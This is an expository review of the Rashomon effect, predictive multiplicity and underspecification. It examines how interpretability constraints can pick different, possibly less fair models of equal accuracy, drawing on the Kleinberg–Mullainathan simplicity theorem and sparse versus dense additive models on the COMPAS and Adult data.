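# When a requirement for interpretability picks a different, worse model among equally accurate ones

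## Equally accurate models and how an interpretability requirement chooses among them

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes the recorded facts of a case (a loan application, a scan, a prison file) and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether the applicant will repay. During training, an algorithm tries candidate functions on past cases and keeps one with a low *loss*, a number that grows with the function's errors. Analysts then test the model on held-out cases, which were not used in training, and its accuracy is the share of these it gets right.

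A person can read some models in full, such as a table of points or a short chain of if-then rules, but not a neural network with millions of connection weights. Courts, doctors and regulators often want a model that a person can follow when its predictions affect someone's liberty, health or credit. An *interpretability constraint* is any restriction on a model's form or training that serves this purpose. Most debate about these constraints concerns how much they reduce accuracy. But most prediction problems have many solutions of nearly equal accuracy, so a constraint may change which model is used without reducing accuracy. The resulting model may depend on different inputs, distribute its errors differently across groups of people, or fail in different circumstances.

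### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave this abundance of good models its usual name, the Rashomon effect, in *Statistical Modeling*. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people testify about one incident, reporting the same facts but telling very different stories. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses only five. There are about 140,000 five-variable subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

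People often cut variables to get an equation they can read, so the five-variable search already resembles an interpretability constraint. Breiman thought that cutting variables made the problem of multiple equally accurate models worse. He warned that when a logistic regression is reduced from 15 variables to 4, a slight change in the data will very possibly produce a different four-variable model and a different conclusion about which variables matter.

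The formal version needs a class of models F, a loss L and a tolerance ε. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the *Rashomon set* is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most the best loss plus ε. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measured the tolerance from a chosen reference model, which could be a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Singh and Castillo (2026), for instance, measure it from the best model, as above, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Under either definition, the set depends on the model class, so the Rashomon set of all five-variable equations differs from that of all neural networks, even on the same data.

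Fisher and his co-workers measured how much each model in the set relies on a given variable. They scrambled the variable so that it carried no information about the outcome, then divided the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubles without it. The lowest and highest ratios across the Rashomon set give a range. If the range for race runs from 1 to 2, for example, whether the chosen model uses race depends on the criteria other than accuracy that guide the choice.

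### Conflicting predictions for the same person

Two models can use different variables and still make the same prediction for everyone. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore separates the number of near-optimal models from how much they disagree about individual cases. This disagreement is called *predictive multiplicity*, and Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction under the best model would flip under at least one other model in the Rashomon set. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could flip if a single other model from that set replaced the best one.

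Their toy example shows how much models can conflict even when they must have exactly the same accuracy. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 cases for each combination, and the outcome is positive exactly when one feature is present and the other absent. A linear rule can get at most 75 cases right, and four different linear rules do so. Any two of them conflict on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, since no case receives the same prediction from all four.

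Real data gave less extreme figures. On the COMPAS records, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled to examine a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the 5,380 people. Marx and his colleagues allowed one more percentage point of error and found a competing classifier that reversed 17% of the predictions. For 44% of people, at least one competitor reversed the prediction. This share, the ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight such datasets. It also differed by race. Predictions of violent rearrest depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

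When two models conflict on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the share of conflicts cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, or twice the best error plus ε. This limit is about 66% for COMPAS and 5% for a problem with a best error of 2%. Noisy problems, such as predicting what people will do years from now, leave the most room for conflict.

The 17% and 44% are maxima, which Marx and his colleagues computed by searching for the models that disagreed most. Singh and Castillo measured typical disagreement instead. They used data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to build 78 scoring systems with small whole-number weights and similar accuracy. Two systems drawn at random agreed about a person in the test data 91% of the time, although their weights differed a good deal. This is evidence against alarm, but about 30% of the people still got conflicting answers from at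 least one pair of systems. That 30% is the closest counterpart of ambiguity, rather than the 9% average disagreement, so the finding is closer to the COMPAS result than it looks. Singh and Castillo also note that their systems had to satisfy extra conditions, such as never lowering the risk score for a worse record. They suggest that these conditions may have helped produce the agreement, which would mean that a well-chosen constraint reduces arbitrariness.

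### The same training, different failures

The competing models discussed so far differ on ordinary data. Differences that appear only elsewhere are harder to catch. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can return many models that perform similarly on held-out data but behave differently under other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues introduced this sense of the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They changed only the random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights) and kept the data, the architecture and all other settings fixed. They then ran *stress tests*, which use data chosen to reveal behaviour that average accuracy doesn't show.

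One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The wider spread, rather than the expected drop in average accuracy, is the evidence for underspecification, because the copies differed only by chance.

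D'Amour and colleagues found that language models with about equal accuracy differed in how strongly they had learned a gender stereotype. They trained BERT, an early language model, from five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched human scores about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between their scores for sentences about professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The strength of a model's stereotype had little relation to how well it did the task.

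A gender stereotype is one kind of *spurious feature*, which is an input or a pattern in the inputs that predicts the label in the training data but not in data where that correlation breaks. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model comes to use one. Sometimes using the feature improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so the most accurate model on such photographs must use the ink, and every well-trained copy will do so. Under underspecification, other models are equally accurate without the feature, and chance determines whether training produces one that uses it. A constraint that rules out using the ink therefore lowers measured accuracy, while one that rules out a feature of the underspecified kind can leave accuracy unchanged. For example, copies of a model of acute kidney injury relied to varying degrees on the time stamps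 in patients' records, but when the researchers trained the model without the time stamps, it lost no accuracy on ordinary test data.

The usual way to detect a spurious feature is to look at the cases where it misleads the model. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group of cases where the model does worst. In Waterbirds, a benchmark where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, those cases are the exceptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% under ordinary training and 80.8% after rebalancing the training data towards the exceptions. Choosing a model by average accuracy does not help. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), tuning on validation accuracy produced models that relied on the shortcut, most heavily where the misleading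 feature was simple, such as background brightness. This is a reason to be careful with constraints that favour few or simple inputs.

Recent studies have found the same dependence on chance in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on the familiar type of speech but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection. The seed also explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, against 8.3% for a design choice about how far to compress the audio. For gender and age the design choice mattered far more than the seed, and with about twice the training data the seed no longer had the larger effect on most measures. In text models, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025)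 reports a case in which one fine-tuning recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Larger scale reduces this dependence somewhat. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while small ones never do. Predictions converged least on rare words, so the remaining variation seems to be concentrated where data are sparse.

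### Where a constraint acts

Interpretability constraints enter at different points, and they move the choice of model in different ways.

A *restricted model class* contains only models of the required form. Singh and Castillo's scoring systems, for example, could give their 43 features only the weights 0 to 9, 25, 50 and 100. If the permitted class contains a model within ε of the best model of any kind, the restriction need not increase the loss by more than ε. This bound does not determine which features the model relies on. In genetics, many variants are so closely correlated that analysts keep one representative from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear risk scores for eye pressure with different representatives. All did about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients of other backgrounds, where the standard rule for picking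 representatives did no better than picking at random.

*A penalty in the loss* leaves the class alone and makes the undesired models more expensive. Training now minimises L(f) + λC(f), where C(f) is a score for complexity (or for explanations that people reject) and λ sets its weight. Let p be the model that has the lowest total. Its total cannot exceed that of the most accurate model f*, so L(p) + λC(p) ≤ L(f*) + λC(f*), and therefore

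L(p) − L(f*) ≤ λ[C(f*) − C(p)].

With a small λ, the penalised model stays inside the Rashomon set and the penalty works as a tie-breaker, but training with the penalty reaches only part of the set. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, using different strengths of the two most common penalties. They found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% across all linear models. The part of the set that training reaches depends on the form of the penalty.

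Some architectures build the readable part into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose output must pass through a library of concepts fixed before training, and presents this as a way to narrow the Rashomon set during training. Every run then breaks its output down into the same concepts, so explanations can be compared between runs. The models in the narrower set may still depend on the wrong things.

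D'Amour and colleagues argue that when many models tie on accuracy, adding a constraint can select a better-behaved one without reducing accuracy. This is true if the constraint tracks good behaviour. Readability wasn't designed to do that, so requiring it may select a better model or a worse one. It may also leave many models tied. After Marx and colleagues used a fairness criterion to break ties on COMPAS, 102 models still remained.

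### Losing accuracy, and keeping it with a different model

An interpretability requirement can cause two harms that are easy to confuse. The first is that it may exclude all the accurate models, so that people get more wrong predictions overall. Breiman thought this was the normal case. For example, on a set of handwritten digits, a single readable decision tree got 17.1% of the test cases wrong, while a forest of many trees got 6.2% wrong. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes this trade-off, arguing that simple accurate models usually exist. Even if that is right, the requirement can still cause the second harm, which is to change who bears the errors, or when they occur, without reducing accuracy.

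A small calculation shows how much an average can hide. Of 10,000 people, 200 belong to a minority.

| | Errors among the 9,800 | Errors among the 200 | Overall accuracy | Minority error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 980 | 20 | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 920 | 80 | 90% | 40% |

The models have the same overall accuracy. If B happens to be the readable one, requiring readability quadruples the minority's error rate, and the increase doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The same requirement protects the minority if A is the readable one.

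Allowing a tolerance widens the room further. Let the group make up a share g of the population, and write overall error as g times the group's error plus (1 − g) times everyone else's. If the error among everyone else stays the same, a rise of d in the group's error raises the overall error by gd. The model stays within the tolerance as long as gd ≤ ε, so the group can lose up to

d = ε/g.

With ε = 1% and g = 2%, the minority's error rate can rise by up to 50 percentage points. The tolerance permits 100 more errors than model A makes, and if they all fall on the minority, its error rate rises from 10% to 60% while overall accuracy drops from 90% to 89%. A group that makes up a fifth of the population could lose up to 5 points, and one that makes up 1% or less has no protection. These limits hold only if the number of errors elsewhere doesn't change. Under model B, the minority's error rate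 is 30 points higher than under model A even with no tolerance, because 60 fewer errors among the majority offset 60 more among the 200 people in the minority.

The formula shows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses that question by studying the largest possible Rashomon set, which contains every assignment of yes or no to the people in the data whose accuracy is close enough to the best. A model drawn at random from this set is much less fair than the fairest one that a deliberate search can find. As the data grow, the average member's accuracy also approaches the lowest level the set allows. Many of these assignments could never come from ordinary training, so the result does not carry over directly to rule lists or networks. It does suggest that a criterion that ignores group membership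 is unlikely to select the fairest model by chance. There is also a mathematical argument that simplification in particular can work against disadvantaged groups.

### What a fair comparison requires

To show that a constraint changed the model for the worse, a study needs a *matched comparison* between constrained and unconstrained models with about equal held-out accuracy, over several training runs. If their accuracy differs, the less accurate model may make more errors in some group only because it makes more errors everywhere.

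The difference must also exceed what changing the seed alone produces. Ginjala and colleagues require two single runs to differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations of the spread across seeds. In their speech data, this threshold was 0.30, measured as the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups divided by the overall error rate, though they caution that six runs determine such thresholds only to an order of magnitude. For D'Amour's pixelated images, the same rule gives a threshold of 6.6 points, which averaging ten runs of each kind of model would lower to about 2. Many published differences look weaker by this measure. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), two training methods tie at 90.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds and differ in worst-group accuracy, 64.9% against 73.1%, but the higher figure has a margin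 of 7.1 points either way.

Groups must be large enough for their error rates to be measured reliably. If the true error rate is 40%, the estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points in a group of 200 and 11 points in a group of 20. The Catalan prison study meets the other conditions well. Over ten seeds, the readable scoring system matched boosted decision trees, a much less readable kind of model, on balanced accuracy (70.0% against 70.7%). Its largest gap in false alarm rates between groups was 2.5 points, against 11.4 for the trees, which counts in favour of the constraint. But women made up under 4% of all releases, or about 70 people in the test year if that share held, and on the training data the scoring system had the larger gap, at 30.1 points against 17.8.

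Finally, a study has to give a reason for calling the chosen model worse, such as higher error in an identifiable group or dependence on an input that will stop being predictive where the model is to be used. Different weights or variables are not enough, and neither are errors on different people if those errors are no more numerous or concentrated than the other model's. Whether a reason applies can depend on the site. For example, a kidney model that relies on the hour at which nurses draw blood is a worse choice for a hospital that is about to change its rounds, but may do no harm in one that isn't.

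## A theorem on simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue mathematically that simplifying a model harms disadvantaged groups. Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays to simplify its ranking of applicants. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays can no longer show it. If such essays are rarer among disadvantaged students because their schools had less money, an applicant's background becomes a clue to the quality of the unread essay. A college that only wants the best students then has a reason to mark applicants down for being disadvantaged.

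Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that both effects follow from a broad class of simplifications. Their proofs compare simple rules with more accurate ones, so they don't directly show what happens among equally accurate models.

### The model

Each applicant has a set of features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true qualification, meaning whatever the institution wants to select for. Group membership does not enter f, so two people with the same features are equally qualified whichever group they belong to. The disadvantage lies in how often members of D have the features that make f high. Let μ(x, A) be the share of the population that belongs to A and has features x, and define μ(x, D) likewise. The *disadvantage condition* is that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

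μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D).

In words, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with every step up in qualification.

A rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the cell's average f. The institution admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards until its places run out, choosing at random within the last cell it reaches. A rule is *simple* if each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. Decision trees produce such cells, and so does dropping variables. A rule is *non-trivial* if at least one cell mixes people with different values of f. *Efficiency* is the average f of the people admitted, and *equity* is the share of them who belong to D. A technical assumption rules out coincidental ties between averages.

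### Every simple rule can be improved

Every non-trivial simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. An institution should prefer the alternative no matter how it weighs the two measures.

In this example, the simple rule puts 110 applicants in a single cell and treats them alike. Group A has 60 applicants with f = 1 and 20 with f = 0.5, while group D has 10 and 20. The ratio of A to D applicants is 6 to 1 at f = 1 and 1 to 1 at f = 0.5, so the disadvantage condition holds. The institution has 70 places.

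| Order of admission | Average f | D's share of places |
|---|---|---|
| At random (the simple rule) | 0.818 | 27.3% |
| D's 10 strong applicants first, then at random | 0.829 | 31.4% |
| At random, with A's 20 weaker applicants last | 0.889 | 33.3% |
| A's 60 strong applicants first, then at random | 0.943 | 8.6% |
| By group average (0.875 for A, 0.667 for D) | 0.875 | 0% |
| By f | 1.000 | 14.3% |

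Ranking D's ten strong applicants first improves both measures, because they are better than the cell's average and belong to D. Moving A's weaker applicants to the back also improves both. These moves are possible whenever a simple rule has a mixed cell containing both groups, and they make up the easier part of the proof.

The harder case is a rule that already uses group membership, so that each mixed cell holds only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the disadvantage condition to show that some A applicant must score higher than a D applicant with identical features. Partly correcting that discrepancy gives the improvement.

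The theorem guarantees that some better rule exists, but it doesn't show that complex rules in general treat D better. Ranking by f is the most accurate rule possible, and it cuts D's share from 27.3% to 14.3%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a similar case. They consider the intuition that simpler rules are fairer misleading, because other rules beat the simple one on both measures. But an institution freed from a simplicity requirement has no reason to look for those rules unless it cares about equity. If it cares only about efficiency and can observe f, it will rank by f.

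### A reason to use group membership

The other theorem concerns non-trivial rules that ignore group membership. Splitting each cell of such a rule into its A members and its D members, and giving each part its own average, raises efficiency and lowers equity. In the example, A's average of 0.875 puts all 80 of its applicants ahead of D's 30, and D gets no places. Knowing the groups would not have helped the institution if it had been ranking by f. The proof uses the disadvantage condition to show that A's average exceeds D's in any set of two or more feature combinations, so splitting a mixed cell always moves its A members up and its D members down.

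A tight limit on the number of variables can make the incentive stronger. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider applicants who are qualified if they have at least two of three qualities. Suppose the groups are equally large, each A applicant has each quality with probability 90%, and each D applicant has each with probability 10%. An institution admits half the applicants and may look at only one variable. If it looks at one of the qualities, 91.0% of those it admits are qualified. If it looks at group membership, it admits only A applicants, and 97.2% of them are qualified. The best one-variable rule therefore uses group membership, the only variable that has no effect on qualification. Group membership is a spurious feature here because it predicts qualification only while the three qualities are unevenly distributed between the groups.

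Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a real-world analogue, Agan and Starr's field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where the laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race. The experiment studied human decisions after a legal ban on one input, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't test interpretable models.

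### Whether the better rule must use group membership

The two improving rules in the table, like those in the general proof, treat A and D applicants with the same features differently. The law may forbid this. US lenders, for example, may not consider race or sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from the FDIC, a bank regulator. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give three reasons for allowing group membership in the analysis. The improving rules use it to repair harm that simplification caused, the group may be one that institutions can lawfully consider (such as people from poor regions), and lawmakers need to know the drawbacks of a ban.

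The theorem is much weaker if rules are banned from using group membership. In the example cell, a group-blind rule can only choose how many strong and how many weaker applicants to admit. Half of the weaker applicants belong to D, compared with one in seven of the strong applicants, so admitting a weaker applicant in place of a strong one lowers efficiency and raises D's expected share. No group-blind rule beats random admission on both efficiency and D's share, and the simple rule is one of several possible compromises between them. In larger cells, too, the disadvantage condition implies that a group-blind rule favouring the cell's better-qualified members reduces D's share.

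Some cells do allow group-blind improvements, but they are odd. Suppose a cell contains 100 people at each of f = 1, 0.6 and 0, of whom 5, 40 and 50 respectively belong to D. A rule that treats all 300 alike has an efficiency of 0.533 and an equity of 31.7%. Another rule ranks the middle hundred first and pools the strongest with the weakest behind them, which few institutions could defend to their strongest applicants. It raises efficiency to 0.6 and equity to 40% for the first hundred places, and is no worse on either measure at any admission rate.

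Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, find a similar dividing line using a different model. A regulator controls the inputs, a developer then picks the most accurate algorithm, and unfairness is the gap between two groups' error rates. When the regulator can use group membership and can blur inputs as well as ban them, banning a further input makes every regulator worse off, as long as the input would change some decisions for the group with the higher error rate. Without group membership as an input, a ban can be the best choice. In their example, an input reveals the truth about everyone in one group and is right 60% of the time for the other. Both groups have an error rate of 50% without the input, and the rates are 0% and 40% with it. A regulator who cares only about the gap would ban the input, even though both groups would then get worse predictions.

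The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), concludes that sacrificing both groups' accuracy for fairness is justified only when the inputs are *group skewed*. Roughly, inputs are group skewed when one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other group.

Complex models may also use group differences without anyone intending it. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's benefit and group fairness come from thresholds that differ by group. It also notes that black-box training aimed at such trade-offs can produce these thresholds implicitly. They would be easier to spot in a readable rule.

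### Holding accuracy nearly equal

Random admission from the example cell gives an average f of 0.818 when 1.0 is possible, so the simple rule is far outside any reasonable Rashomon set. The rules that improve on it are all more accurate too, so the theorem doesn't compare equally accurate models.

To see what remains when accuracy is nearly equal, let the weaker applicants have f = 1 − s, where s was 0.5 above. If a share k of the people admitted are weaker applicants, the average f is 1 − ks. This is within ε of the best possible as long as

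k ≤ ε/s.

Like the ε/g bound on a group's extra errors, this shows how much room a tolerance leaves. With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, only one of the 70 places can go to a weaker applicant, and D's share stays within two points of 14.3%. With s = 0.02, half the places can go to weaker applicants. Every rule in the table is then within the tolerance, and D's share under each rule is the same as before, because it depends only on how many people of each kind the rule admits. A rule that admitted all 30 members of D would also be within the tolerance and would give D 42.9% of the places.

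So part of the theorem still holds. Ranking D's strong applicants first still raises D's share by four points, although it now improves average f by only 0.0004. But other rules within the tolerance are much worse for D than the simple one, and the most accurate gives D about half as many places as the simple rule does. The incentive to use group membership also remains, because splitting the cell by group adds 0.0023 to average f. That split leaves D with no places. A developer who chooses on accuracy alone would make it, but one who ignores differences below 1% would have no reason to.

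*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examined scoring systems and decision diagrams, which resemble flowcharts, and found that their Rashomon sets contained both models that favoured women and models that favoured men. At a fixed tolerance, requiring sparser models narrowed the range of achievable fairness. A sparsity requirement can therefore rule out the fairest of the accurate models, but it does not necessarily make the chosen model less fair.

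### Which models the theorem covers

The definition of a simple rule covers shallow decision trees and variable selection, but a more general form of the improvement theorem applies to any rule that ignores group membership and puts people with different values of f in the same cell, however many cells it has. A group-blind black box with a million cells can be improved in the same sense as a tree with three leaves, provided that its scores are true averages. The improvement may be smaller for the black box, but the theorem sets no minimum size in either case, so it is weak evidence against readability as such.

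The better rule may be short and readable, such as "D's strong applicants first, then everyone else." In other cases it would be hard to explain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that sometimes every better rule must use a lottery to separate applicants who have identical features and belong to the same group.

The theorem does not cover linear models. They add up weighted features instead of averaging over cells, so when people receive a given score, their average f need not equal that score. The theorem also excludes points-based scoring systems like those built for the Catalan prisons, and additive models generally. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models.

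The theorems also require a stronger disadvantage condition than a lower average for D. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's counterexamples, A averages 0.182 and D averages 0.174, but D has more people with the best combination of two features. When a rule ignores the less important feature, splitting its cells by group ranks D's applicants ahead of comparable A applicants (0.825 against 0.72 in the top cell), so using group membership improves both efficiency and equity. The weakest condition that would preserve the theorems is unknown.

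In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal showed that the improvement theorem needs no disadvantage condition when the simple rule is group-blind. He also proved it for a fairness measure based on errors, with more weight on errors that hurt D. His improving rule again moves some of D's strong applicants forward. Without the condition, however, the argument doesn't depend on which group is disadvantaged, so the same proof shows that every simple group-blind rule can be improved in both accuracy and A's share of places, as happens in the table when A's strong applicants go first. For group-blind rules, then, the improvement theorem mostly reflects the value of extra information, including group membership, whereas the theorem about incentives depends on disadvantage.

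Both versions assume that every applicant can supply every feature. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, 2020) models applicants who face unequal barriers to taking a test. Dropping the test removes information, which can hurt students from unusual backgrounds most, but requiring it keeps some of them from applying. Which effect is larger depends on what else the college knows and who would apply.

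The empirical evidence is similarly mixed. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) discuss the theorem in their survey, *SoK*, alongside an experiment that varied how many features a classifier could use. The effect on fairness depended mainly on how the sensitive attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated, and Ferry and colleagues describe the trade-off as complex and specific to the data. The theorem does not cover additive models, so with those models any loss to a particular group has to be measured.

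## Sparse and dense additive models on recidivism and income data

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up contributions, each of which depends on one input variable alone. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D).

The left side is the log odds of the outcome. Each f is a curve fitted to the data, and plotting it shows, for example, how the predicted risk of rearrest changes with age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

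In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained nine kinds of GAM and two unrestricted kinds of model on ten datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best GAMs averaged 86.6%, the same as boosted trees that can combine several variables. But GAMs with nearly equal accuracy often had very different curves. Chang and colleagues suspected that training methods with *feature sparsity*, meaning that they rely on few variables, would serve small groups worse.

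### Taking turns or picking the strongest

The main comparison is between two versions of one method. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one variable and corrects a little of the error left by earlier trees. EBM takes the variables in turn, so each gets the same number of trees. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), this rotation makes the order of the variables irrelevant and limits the effects of correlation between them. The other version, EBM-BF (for "best first"), builds each new tree on whichever variable reduces the error most.

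A simplified linear example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose an outcome depends on prior convictions with a weight of 1 and on race with a weight of 0.2. Both variables have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Before training, the covariance with the outcome is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 for convictions and 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 for race. The greedy method adds weight only to convictions until that weight reaches 0.8, when both variables have the same covariance with the remaining error. The method that alternates between variables adds weight to both from the start. The table compares the two models at a point where they are equally accurate.

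| | Weight on convictions | Weight on race |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Greedy method | 0.80 | 0 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Both methods would reach the true weights with enough training. In practice, training stops earlier, when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. The greedy model then shows no effect of race, because the weight on convictions has absorbed it, and the other model overstates the effect by half. Chang and colleagues accept that they cannot easily tell which model is closer to the causal truth. They prefer the dense one because it draws attention to a possible bias.

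Something similar happens in the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes some weights to exactly zero. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when two variables are equally good stand-ins for one hidden factor, the lasso tends to select one or the other with equal probability. The other variable enters the model only after most of the useful variables. This is one source of the instability that Breiman warned about.

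To measure sparsity, Chang and colleagues start with only the constant f₀ of a trained GAM and add its curves back one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most. They plot the remaining error after each step, scaled to run from 100 down to 0, and call the normalized area under this line the *feature density*. It is near 0 if one variable accounts for almost all of the reduction in error and near 50 if all variables contribute equally. EBM averaged 20.4 across the ten datasets and EBM-BF averaged 16.2.

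### Losses by group

Chang and colleagues compared the two versions by group on two datasets that fairness researchers often use. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The data they used has six variables and 6,172 people, 45.5% of whom are labeled as reoffenders. The label records new arrests, so a model with a low loss predicts arrests well, but not necessarily crimes. Singh and Castillo point out that arrest rates often differ between groups. Adult has 14 variables and 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

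The loss is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. EBM's loss of 0.586 on COMPAS corresponds to a typical q of about 56%. The table shows EBM's loss and the percentage change in loss for EBM-BF and for EBM trained without race or without sex.

| Group | People | EBM loss | EBM-BF | EBM without race | EBM without sex |
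|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, all** | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.49% | +0.10% | +0.23% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.72% | +0.06% | +0.57% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% | −0.23% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | +1.45% | +0.31% | +0.95% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.48% | +6.08% | −1.14% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.26% | +1.39% | −5.32% |
| Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | +0.82% | −0.30% | +0.99% |
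| **Adult, all** | 32,561 | 0.265 | +5.27% | +0.15% | +2.34% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | +5.17% | +0.02% | +2.27% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | +5.37% | +0.98% | +4.77% |
| Asian or Pacific | 1,039 | 0.309 | +5.61% | +0.73% | +1.29% |
| Native American | 311 | 0.204 | +7.13% | +5.61% | −1.62% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | +19.05% | +1.04% | +0.47% |
| Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | +7.39% | +0.26% | +5.78% |

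Chang and colleagues conclude that the sparser method is unfair to rare groups. On COMPAS the two models are well matched overall, but the most striking figure rests on 31 Asian defendants. Their average loss rises from 0.470 to 0.500, a total of 0.93 across the group. One person could account for nearly all of this, since a person's loss rises by 0.92 when the probability given to their actual outcome drops from 50% to 20%. Chang and colleagues trained each model five times and held out 15% of the data for testing. If the group losses come from these test sets, each run tested about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans.

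They report the spread across runs for AUC but not for the group losses, so readers cannot check whether the differences exceed chance variation. Other work on COMPAS gives reason to doubt that they do. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026), the smallest groups defined by race and sex contain two people, and the uncertainty intervals overlap for models trained to quite different fairness targets. Anyone repeating the comparison could use the test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which adjusts to the size of each group.

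The best-supported increase in loss on COMPAS was for a large group, Black defendants, who make up half the data. Their loss rose by 0.72%, while that of white defendants did not change. If each group is weighted by its size, Black defendants accounted for roughly three quarters of the extra loss. This racial difference is worth following up, but it doesn't fit the explanation that sparse models neglect rare groups.

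On Adult the groups are larger, but the models aren't equally accurate. EBM-BF's overall loss is 5.27% higher, although its AUC is almost the same (92.8% against 93.0%). A model can rank people well and still give badly scaled probabilities, so recalibration might remove part of this difference. The losses for white, Black and Asian people rise by about as much as the overall loss. Among the racial groups, only "Other" and Native Americans stand out, and together they include just 582 people. The 19.05% rise for "Other" is also large partly because this group starts from a very low loss. In absolute terms its loss rises by about 0.026, compared with 0.014 for white people, and EBM-BF still predicts outcomes far better for this group than for white people.

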